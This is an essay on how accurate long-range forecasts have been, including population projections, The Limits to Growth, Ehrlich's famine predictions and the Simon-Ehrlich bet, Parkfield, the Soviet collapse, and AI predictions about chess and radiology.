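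Migration caused at least as much error as births. Demographers predicted its direction correctly in only 60% of cases, and they missed the flow of workers to the Gulf's oil states and the flight of refugees from wars. Their method included migration but had no theory of when a war would start. Migration adds up to zero worldwide, which is one reason the global projections did so much better.

Population projections for 2100 are unlikely to be as accurate, because most of the people alive then will be the children and grandchildren of people not yet born. In 2019 the UN projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100, still growing. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s.

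### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, combined population with food, industry, pollution and natural resources in a computer model called World3. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, commissioned the book. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* puts the book's sales at 10 million copies.

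World3 tracks stocks, such as people, factories and remaining minerals, and the flows that raise or lower them. Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth* describes the model's basic conflict as population and industry, which can grow indefinitely by themselves, running into limits on food, resources and the planet's capacity to absorb pollution. In the "business as usual" scenario, industry uses up the easily mined minerals and must devote more and more of its machinery to extracting the rest. That leaves less for farms, schools, hospitals and new factories. Output falls, and the population falls later.

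A larger stock helps surprisingly little while use grows exponentially. If a resource would last L years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction g each year, it lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gL)}{g}$$

If consumption grows by 2% a year, a resource that would last 250 years at constant consumption lasts 90, and a 500-year supply lasts 120. World3 is more complex than this calculation, but it behaves similarly. Doubling its resources prolonged growth, which then ended in a pollution crisis. Only a scenario in which people also chose smaller families and limited industrial output avoided a decline.

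*The Limits to Growth* claimed that growth would end before 2100 unless the global system changed greatly, and the turning points in its graphs all come after 2000, according to *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021). The book did not predict that the world would run out of resources by 1990, although reviewers began attributing that prediction to it in 1972 and the UN Environment Programme did so again 30 years later.

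It is harder to say how firmly *The Limits to Growth* predicted anything. The team left the vertical scales off its graphs and said it wanted to show general patterns, not exact values. The economist William Nordhaus took the numbers more seriously. In an interview in *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen* (Oltmans, 1973), a Japanese collection of responses to the book, he credited the team with making vague fears explicit and quantitative. He thought the book shocked people because it gave concrete dates, such as 2070 as the date by which pollution or hunger would cause a catastrophe.

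In the title of his main attack, a 1973 paper, Nordhaus accused the modellers of measurement without data. He objected that they had drawn numerical conclusions from equations that no one had checked against the world. Bardi, who defends the book, notes that the paper's direct target was *World Dynamics*, an earlier book by the engineer Jay Forrester, whose method World3 used. Forrester published a 21-page reply, Bardi adds. The charge seems less fair to World3, since its team used a vast amount of data, according to Science for the People. But using data to set plausible values for each equation doesn't show that the equations together describe the world economy. Nordhaus later made a long-range projection himself, a 1977 estimate of global warming. It is one of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored, and it received a skill of 0.67 on warming over time.

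Other economists objected that World3 had no prices, which would rise as a resource became scarce and lead people to use less of it or find substitutes. Robert Solow made one version of this argument, and Herrington replies that governments have not raised taxes on scarce resources as Solow expected. That doesn't answer the broader objection, because market prices can rise without any change in taxes.

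Several researchers have compared World3 with later data. According to *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel 2023), Graham Turner found that the original business-as-usual scenario matched the data best after 30 years and again after 40. Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data on ten variables, including population, food and industrial output per person, and pollution. She counted the variables that each scenario fitted best, allowing ties.

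| Scenario | What happens in World3 | Times it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Business as usual with double the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technological progress | Moderate decline from the cost of technology | 7 |
| Stabilized world | No collapse, and human welfare stays high | 3 |

For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough. Herrington calls the overall match a testament to the team's work, since most values were within 20% of the data. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team had recalibrated the model in the early 1990s, and Herrington scaled several series to match it in 1990 or later. She also acknowledges that the scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so it is too early to tell from the data whether a collapse or a soft landing will follow. Extending the trends of 1990 might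 have matched the values just as well, but she did not test this.

Herrington's figures for the latest rates of change are less favourable to World3. In all four scenarios, food per person and the death rate were moving in the opposite direction from the real figures. She warns that rates over a few years are noisy, but a change of direction is what would distinguish World3's projections from a continuation of past growth.

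Sinick first assumed that the book was a failed prophecy of doom, like Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. After reading the book, its critics and its defenders, he concluded that many people on both sides had seriously misrepresented it. He found that it discussed substitution between resources at length, qualified its claims carefully and made no significant prediction that had turned out wrong. But the dates for most of its claims had not yet arrived, and a conditional claim about the period before 2100 is difficult to refute in 2013. Randers himself had conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the business-as-usual scenario assumed, and had argued that pollution would end growth instead. In both of Herrington's best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within about a decade of her study, so the early 2030s should provide the first real test.

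## Forecasts that left out a feedback

Some economists complained that World3 left out prices, which act as a feedback. A model that leaves out a feedback may still fit past data closely, because the feedback can be too weak to notice until the quantity being forecast has grown large.

### Two curves with the same beginning

If a population N grows at a constant rate r from a starting size N₀, its growth is exponential:

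$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{rt}$$

Now suppose that crowding slows the growth, and that the place can support at most K individuals. The simplest version is logistic growth:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right), \qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/N_0 - 1)e^{-rt}}$$

The feedback is the factor in brackets. It lowers the growth rate by only 1% when N is 1% of K, but by half when N is half of K.

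In an invented example, an ecologist releases ten rabbits on an island and counts 20 after one year, 38 after two and 75 after three. Exponential growth of 95% a year and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 rabbits both fit these counts. The logistic curve assumes that the population would double every year if the rabbits had unlimited room.

| Year | Counted | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
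| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| 2 | 38 | 38.0 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 75 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| 4 | | 145 | 139 |
| 6 | | 550 | 393 |
| 8 | | 2,091 | 721 |
| 10 | | 7,950 | 912 |

Both curves differ from the four counts by an average of 0.3 rabbits. In year 4 they are only 4% apart, a gap that a small counting error could hide, but by year 10 the exponential forecast is almost nine times as high as the other.

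Even an ecologist who knew that the population had a ceiling could not tell from the counts how high it was. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000 and slightly slower early growth fits the counts equally well and reaches about 1,650 in year 10. The ecologist has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how much grass the island grows and how much a rabbit eats.

### Malthus and Jevons

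In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while farmers could at best increase food production by a fixed amount in each such period. At those rates, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and ten times as much food. Malthus included a feedback, because he expected hunger and disease to limit the population to what the land could feed. But farmers increased output much faster than he thought possible. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, credits new crops and farming techniques with preventing the catastrophe in the nineteenth century.

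William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about British coal in 1865. Output was growing by about 3.5% a year, and at that rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,600 million in 1961. Jevons used this figure to show that the growth had to stop. He expected the cost of deep mining to stop it and end Britain's industrial lead. Britain mined about 190 million tons in 1961, partly because oil, which Jevons had dismissed as a substitute, had replaced coal for many uses. He did notice a feedback that others missed. More efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used more coal.

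Malthus and Jevons both knew that exponential growth could not last. They misjudged which response would end it.

### What Ehrlich predicted

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich put a date on the argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opens with the claim that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. In the revised edition (copyright 1971), he extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

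Half of his argument was demographic accounting. World population was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of most poor countries every 20 to 35 years. About 40% of the people in those countries were under 15 and would soon have children. This half of the argument held up well for the period that mattered. Growth at the world rate from 3.5 billion in 1968 gives 4.4 billion in 1980, almost exactly the actual number.

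The other half was about food. Ehrlich wrote that food production in poor countries had fallen behind population growth since about 1958, and that each person on Earth had 2% less to eat in 1966 after bad harvests. Only ten countries grew more than they consumed, and the United States sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year. He quoted Raymond Ewell, an expert on Indian food supplies, who did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980.

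Famines struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. But Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites a widely accepted count by the economist Stephen Devereux of four to five million starvation deaths in that decade, mostly because of war. Even if Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, his forecast was at least 40 times too high. When he wrote, he estimated that at least 3.5 million people were starving to death each year. He used a broader definition than Devereux did, but a forecast of "no change", or 35 million deaths in the decade, would still have been much closer.

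The world's death rate also fell, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The population in 1980 was about what Ehrlich had assumed, so his error was to infer mass starvation from population growth.

### The responses he discounted

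Ehrlich knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice. He called them hopeful signs but thought it too early to judge their potential. He also quoted the forecaster Louis Bean, who believed that India's harvest had reached its maximum of 93 to 95 million tons and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested about 108 million tons in 1970–71. Governments and research institutes were supplying poor countries with high-yield seeds, pesticides and machinery in a campaign later called the Green Revolution.

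He also gave little weight to trade and prices. He treated American grain as a limited surplus that rich countries could give away only temporarily. He listed rising food prices in poor countries and the planting of poorer land as signs of an approaching crisis. They could also be signs of a feedback, because higher prices reward farmers for growing more.

Ehrlich mocked optimists who welcomed every small fall in birth rates, comparing them to someone who expects spring because the temperature rises from five below zero to three below in late December. He understood that industrialization had led families in rich countries to have fewer children, but he expected a huge baby boom in poor countries. He also saw falling death rates mainly as a cause of population growth. The science writer Matt Ridley, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over*, writes that falling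 death rates also slow growth, because parents who expect their children to survive plan smaller families. According to Reason, fertility is now too low to replace the population in more than half of all countries. This response explains why the world has 8.3 billion people today and not the 10.4 billion that steady doubling would have produced, but it was slow, so it does little to explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s did not come.

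Like Malthus, Ehrlich included the harshest feedback on population growth and discounted the ones that act earlier. He called endless doubling absurd and calculated that within about 900 years it would put 100 people on every square yard of the planet. He argued that growth would end through either fewer births or more deaths. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* is therefore only partly fair in describing his method as projecting current behaviour without change.

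The same gap appears in an equation that Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren proposed in 1971:

$$I = P \times A \times T$$

The equation I = P × A × T treats environmental impact as the product of population, affluence (consumption per person) and technology. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, repeats the well-known objection that affluence is total consumption C divided by P, so the equation reduces to I = C × T and population drops out. The algebra is correct, but population still matters because more people at the same standard of living consume more in total. A more serious problem for forecasting is that the equation doesn't specify how affluence and technology change as population grows.

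### Premature or wrong

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) quotes colleagues who admired his research on how plants and insects evolve together. Other writers argued about the famine forecast. The sub-headline of the New York Times obituary said his predictions had "proved premature". A Los Angeles Times column, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), asked which predictions those were, and Ridley also insisted that Ehrlich was wrong, not early.

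Kovarik was more sympathetic, and considered the warnings overstated but plausible at the time because other respected scientists shared the worry. Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on high-yield crops, called the Green Revolution a temporary reprieve and agreed that population growth had to slow. Dorling, in an obituary for the journal *Nature*, concluded that events had not justified Ehrlich's emphasis on population. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected on moral grounds to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called Ehrlich a visionary, given his support for coercive sterilization.

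Ehrlich never accepted that he had been basically wrong. He told Smithsonian magazine that critics kept quoting his scenarios as predictions, and the book does call them "just possibilities". But its prologue states the famine forecast unconditionally, and he made bolder claims elsewhere. In 1970 he said that "the end" would come within 15 years. The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World* reports that he also forecast that cancer would cut American life expectancy to 42 years by 1980.

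Calling the forecast "premature" would be fair only if the famine was still coming. Ehrlich thought it was, and expected rising death rates to bring the population down eventually. That belief had no date, so events in the 1970s could not refute it, but the dated forecast he published failed. Kovarik's point about plausibility is relevant to whether Ehrlich was unreasonable in 1968, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

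### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon built his forecast around the feedback Ehrlich had discounted. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* lists the responses Simon expected when a resource became expensive: people would use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. He argued that these responses would eventually push the price below its original level.

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials that he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket was higher ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would pay. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

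The result depended partly on timing. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) shows that nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier. Tin's price fell partly because an international cartel that had propped it up ran out of money in 1985.

Researchers have therefore replayed the bet with other dates. In *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski tried every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated the bet as a financial investment and simulated repeated bets. The blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports their figures.

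| Replay | How it measured prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation, 98 periods | Ehrlich wins 61% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated price changes | Ehrlich wins 63% |
| Our World in Data | Adjusted for inflation, each metal separately | About even |
| Human Progress | In hours of blue-collar work, 110 periods | Simon wins 54% |
| Human Progress, without US war years | In hours of blue-collar work, 73 periods | Simon wins 70% |

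The winner of the bet depends partly on how prices are measured. Wages have risen much faster than consumer prices since 1900, so measuring metal prices in hours of work favours Simon. That measure reflects how easily workers can afford metal, which is not quite the same as its scarcity. The war years are excluded because the original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended.

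The evidence for Ehrlich is also weaker than it looks, because the 98 periods overlap and contain only about ten separate decades. If every decade were a coin flip, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten about 38% of the time.

One bet can therefore be only weak evidence for either theory. Suppose that Simon had a 60% chance of winning in a given decade if his theory was right, and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely before the bet should give Simon's only a 60% chance of being right after he won.

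The long-run record is more informative. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as it did in 1900, yet inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals are not much different. Supply has responded to demand, as Simon expected, though prices have not fallen steadily.

Ehrlich had wanted to bet on the environment instead of metals. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second wager, on environmental and social trends, and Simon refused. *Care to Wager Again?* found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead after ten years on the trends that researchers could measure directly. Losing a bet doesn't necessarily change the loser's mind. Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, described how James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic when 1990 became the hottest year on record.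 The sceptic said Hansen had been lucky.

### Smoke that stayed low

An alarming forecast that leaves out no feedback can still fail if the forecaster has the wrong value for one quantity. In early 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan and several atmospheric scientists had warned that smoke from such fires might cool a large region and damage harvests in South Asia.

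The physics was reasonable. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, which cools the ground below and heats the smoke, making it rise. If the smoke rises above the rain clouds, it can stay in the air for months. The amount in the air at any time is roughly

$$M = E \times \tau$$

where E is the amount that the fires emit each day and τ is the average number of days that the smoke stays up. Smoke that lasts six months builds up to about 26 times as much as smoke that lasts a week.

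Aircraft measurements showed that most of the smoke stayed in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, where clouds and rain removed it fairly quickly. Temperatures near the fires dropped by several degrees, but the smoke didn't damage South Asia's harvests. Sagan later acknowledged the error. Modellers at the British Meteorological Office, using the same kind of physics, had calculated in spring 1991 that the smoke would stay low and that serious effects would be confined to the Gulf region. Firefighters put out the last well that November, but this doesn't explain the forecast's failure, because the smoke had stayed low from the start.

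### Prevention or false alarm

A self-defeating forecast is harder to recognize, because successful prevention and a false alarm both end with no disaster. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, a rate that multiplies cases by between 64 and 256 over 120 days. The CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease and people did not change their behaviour. It estimated that there were 2.5 times as many cases as were reported, which gave the widely quoted figure of 1.4 million.

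The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by that date, and the whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600. Projected reported cases should be compared with actual reported cases, which makes the projection nearly 30 times too high, not 70. The projection was also conditional. In another scenario from the same model, the epidemic almost ended by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other settings that limited infection. An evaluator can therefore test the model afterwards by entering the isolation and burial practices that people actually adopted and checking whether it produces roughly the real number of cases.

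New cases in Liberia began to fall at about the time the CDC published its projections, before most of the treatment centres built by the US military had opened. Families had already become more careful with the sick and the dead, and burial teams had taken over many funerals. These people were responding to the epidemic, not to the forecast, so the main problem with the projections for Liberia was that they left out this feedback. Sierra Leone's epidemic peaked about two months later, which left more time for foreign aid, and perhaps the forecast, to make a difference.

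The year-2000 problem allows a more direct test. Many computers stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and the date passed with few serious failures. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia spent far less and also had little trouble. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because those countries relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that American companies had already developed.

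Engineers could also check the mechanism in advance by setting a test machine's clock forward to 2000 and seeing what broke. In 2000, an unrepaired hospital laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. This evidence shows that the fault was real, but it is much less certain that it could have stopped power grids or caused a recession, since the surviving errors were mostly small and technicians fixed many of them quickly. Forecasters who still expected disaster in late 1999 can't cite the repairs in their defense, because they already knew about them.

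The defence that Ehrlich's warning prevented the famines is weak. Breeders had developed the new wheat and rice before his book appeared, and he mentioned their work in it. Any births his warning averted after 1968 could have done little to reduce demand for food in the 1970s. He had also ruled out this defence by writing that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths. Acting on the alarm also did harm. Smithsonian magazine reports that his statements contributed to a wave of fear about population, in which governments and international organizations promoted sterilization, often by force. Many Indian states required it for access to water, ration cards or medical care, and India sterilized more than eight million people in 1975 alone.

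## Forecasts right about direction and wrong about timing or form

The description "right but too early" fits some forecasters better than it fits Ehrlich. An earthquake struck Parkfield, California, as two geophysicists had predicted, but more than eleven years after their deadline. A computer beat the world chess champion about 30 years later than two pioneers of AI had expected.

### Why the date is harder than the direction

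To get the direction right, a forecaster only needs to know whether a quantity is rising or falling. To get the date right, she also needs its present level, its rate of change and the threshold at which the event happens. If a quantity doubles every D days, the time it takes to grow from N₀ to a threshold M is

$$t = D \log_2(M/N_0)$$

When a quantity doubles quickly, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the threshold and still get the date nearly right. Suppose a weed covers one square metre of a pond and doubles its area every three days. It will fill a pond of 1,000 square metres in about 30 days. If the pond is actually ten times as large, the weed needs another log₂ 10, or 3.3, doublings, which take 10 days. The same tenfold error shifts the date by 83 years for a population that doubles every 25 years, the rate Malthus assumed.

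The skill horizon of weather forecasts follows the same formula. Errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the threshold. If the weed doubles every four days instead of three, the small pond takes 40 days to fill rather than 30, so an error of one third in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a tenfold error in the size of the pond.

When a quantity changes at a steady rate, the error in the forecast date for crossing a threshold is the error in the threshold divided by that rate. At 0.2 °C of warming per decade, misjudging the threshold by 0.1 °C makes the date wrong by five years.

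Some events also need a trigger. A forest may spend years dry enough to burn before lightning strikes. Suppose an event happens every 22 years on average. If the intervals typically vary by three years, a forecaster who knows the date of the last event can give a 95% window about 12 years wide. If the events come completely at random, the 95% window runs from about seven months to 81 years after the last one. Waiting doesn't narrow this window, because after 20 years without an event the expected wait is still 22 years.

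### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield lies on the San Andreas fault, where two plates of the Earth's crust slide past each other. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or every 21.9 years on average. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) attributed this pattern to a patch of the fault that stays stuck while the plates keep moving, so stress builds up until the patch breaks. They assumed that each earthquake releases about 60 cm of movement and that this movement accumulates at 2.8 cm a year, which implies an earthquake about every 21 years.

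They predicted the next one for 1988, give or take 5.2 years, with 95% confidence. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), where both men worked, the prediction was unusually precise and confident, and a national panel of experts endorsed the method behind it.

The actual intervals were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh thought that a smaller shock nearby might have set off the 1934 earthquake a decade early, before the stress reached its limit, and they left the 1934 earthquake out when they calculated the date. The other five dates fall almost on a straight line. Their model allowed an earthquake to be early but never late. If they had used all five intervals and assumed they follow a bell curve, the standard calculation would have given a 95% window from about 1967 to 2010.

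The earthquake forecast for Parkfield had not happened by the end of January 1993. It came on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6, on the same stretch of the fault. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* describes the forecast as "sort of, but not exactly, a failure", because Bakun and Lindh had left a 5% chance of no earthquake in the forecast period. CISN, California's earthquake-monitoring network, considers the timing a clear failure.

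In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh warned that the 95% interval meant very little with so few data, and gave two other estimates of the chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. One method gave 67%, and the assumption that earthquakes come at random gave 31%. The chance of no earthquake by then was therefore 5% under the headline forecast, 33% under the 67% estimate and 69% under the random model. The quiet period that followed was almost 14 times as likely under the random model as under the headline forecast, but only about twice as likely as under the 67% estimate. The stuck patch did eventually break, so the forecast's clearest failure was its assumption that the patch breaks on a regular schedule.

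Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake was not the predicted one, because it differed in character as well as timing. The ruptures of 1934 and 1966 started at the north-western end of the patch and ran south-east, while the 2004 rupture ran the other way. Jackson and Kagan add that a simple model without the mechanism would also have given reason to expect such an event. If earthquakes occurred at random at the historical rate, there would have been a 58% chance of one between the publication of the prediction and September 2004.

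### The end of the Soviet Union

Geologists can measure how fast stress builds on a fault, but nobody had a comparable measurement for the Soviet Union. Even so, a few people forecast its end well before 1991. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik did so in his 1970 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, and the French demographer Emmanuel Todd in his 1976 book *The Final Fall*. The American sociologist Randall Collins wrote his forecast around 1980 and published it in 1986.

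| | Mechanism | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalrik | A rigid bureaucracy and discontented nationalities | 1980–85 | A long war with China |
| Todd | Economic failure, visible in rising infant mortality | 10 to 30 years after 1976 | Internal breakdown, form left open |
| Collins | An empire with too many enemies and too much territory to defend | The coming decades | Loss of territory, then a split along ethnic lines |
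| What happened | Historians still disagree | 1991 | Eastern Europe broke away in 1989 and the Soviet republics followed, mostly without war |

Amalrik's date for the fall of the Soviet regime was only six years off, but the war with China that he expected to cause it never happened. He had based the date on how he expected that war to unfold, so it was close partly by luck. Todd's forecast was not wrong about direction, timing or form, though its window was 20 years wide. Collins was largely right about how the collapse would happen but did not commit to a particular year.

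When Edward Tiryakian questioned on a mailing list whether Collins had predicted the collapse, Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, replied that Collins had, but that the correct prediction might have been luck. Sanderson wasn't convinced that overextension was the right explanation. Three forecasters in the table reached the same conclusion from three different mechanisms, so the collapse alone doesn't show which mechanism, if any, was the main cause.

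Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, gives a reason why nobody could have known the date. People who live under a repressive government hide what they think of it. Suppose that one person in a group of ten would protest alone, and the other nine would join once they saw 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 protesters respectively. The first person protests and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two people waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. She joins, which makes two, so the next person joins, and soon all ten are in the street.

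The two groups look the same until the protest begins, and a survey would not find the difference if people lie about their views. The government's weakness may be visible for years, but the date depends on a small change in what a few people privately think. Kuran's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that give a date, and it is compatible with Collins's claim that an overextended empire will sooner or later lose territory. A philosopher is more sceptical in the blog post *Large predictions in history* (2013), doubting that even well-established trends are a promising basis for predicting large historical changes.

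### A chess champion within ten years

In a 1957 lecture, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the following ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

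Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the reasons Simon and Newell gave for their forecasts. They had written a program that found proofs in logic. Other researchers had programs that composed music, designed small electric motors, played draughts fairly well and played chess at a basic level. Simon and Newell admitted that such programs were still very few, but they based their forecasts on how fast research was advancing.

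IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 30 years later than Simon and Newell had forecast. They had no measurement of how much computing power a program would need to beat a champion. If computing power doubled every two years and nothing else affected the date, a 30-year delay is 15 doublings, so they would have underestimated the requirement by a factor of about 33,000.

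Simon and Newell were also wrong about the method. Their lecture was about heuristics, the rules of thumb that let people solve problems without trying every possibility. The chess program they wrote with Cliff Shaw was meant to imitate the play of human masters, and it took more than an hour per move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Deep Blue won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. The outcome they predicted came true, but it is weak evidence for their theory of how machines would achieve it.

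### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Hinton found it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, both of which have now passed.

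The number of radiologists in the United States has grown instead. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* counted 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which uses a narrower count, found 27,197 in 2021 (Becker's ASC, *Number of active physicians by specialty*) and 28,618 in 2024 (Becker's Physician Leadership, *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*). Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 jobs. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 1,478 training positions that year, 5% more than in 2025.

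However, the number of applicants for first-year posts in diagnostic radiology has fallen to 1,741, 14% below its 2023 peak, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*. Hospitals still filled 97.6% of the posts, and it's unclear from these figures whether fear of AI kept anyone away.

Hinton's forecast rested on image reading, and that part has come closest to being right, though after ten years it was still only partly true. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But the accuracy of such models can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* (August 2026), the radiologist Álvaro Palazón says AI reads emergency chest and bone images about as well as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a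 specialist.

The larger mistake was to infer the number of radiology jobs from how well AI could read images. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors and patients. If AI took over all the reading, the same radiologists could handle 1.56 times as many cases (1 / 0.64). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%.

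Growth on that scale has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Doctors ordered more scans because the service was faster. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%, and according to Mousa no radiologists lost their jobs. Jevons had seen the same effect in the demand for coal.

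The 36% figure may be out of date. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. The reader gave more weight to payment and approval rules. US public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis made by software alone. These rules could change faster than the job, so the shortage of radiologists in 2026 is not good evidence about 2040.

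In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI. That forecast is more defensible, but it doesn't support his earlier advice. Like Arrhenius, he had a reasonable mechanism for one step of his forecast but was guessing about the next.

### Who deserves credit

In 1998 a computer scientist emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

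A forecast can be useful without a correct date. Seismologists surrounded Parkfield with instruments because of the 1985 prediction. The instruments were still running in 2004, when they recorded a large earthquake in more detail than anyone had before. People who warn about advanced AI often argue similarly that its outcome is easier to predict than its date.

The objection is that a forecast without a date can never fail. Suppose every empire has a 2% chance of breaking up in any given year, regardless of its economy or army. Someone who knows nothing about an empire but predicts its breakup has an 18% chance of being right within ten years, 45% within 30 and 87% within a century. A forecaster can also keep moving the date, as supporters of fusion power have done. Jackson and Kagan similarly complain that seismologists have since added more adjustable parameters to the theory behind the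 Parkfield prediction, making the theory harder to prove wrong.

How much a forecast's timing matters depends on the decision. A family in Parkfield that strengthened its house in 1985 did the right thing, even though the earthquake came in 2004. But a medical student considering radiology in 2016 needed to know when AI might replace radiologists, because someone who began training that year has since entered a well-paid profession with a severe shortage of staff. Even if AI replaces every radiologist in 2040, the 2016 advice to stop training them was bad.

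Simon's assessment is too generous. He and Newell chose the ten-year limit themselves, and none of the four predictions clearly came true within it. They deserve credit for seeing that a computer could become champion, which many people at the time doubted, but not for the forecast as they stated it.

### Signs named in advance

Forecasters can test a long-range forecast before its date arrives by naming intermediate signs and saying when each should appear. Suppose a mechanism has a 50% chance of being right, and the forecaster names three independent signs, each twice as likely to appear if the mechanism is right as if it is wrong. Seeing all three raises that chance to 89%. If the signs don't appear, the forecaster learns early that something is wrong.

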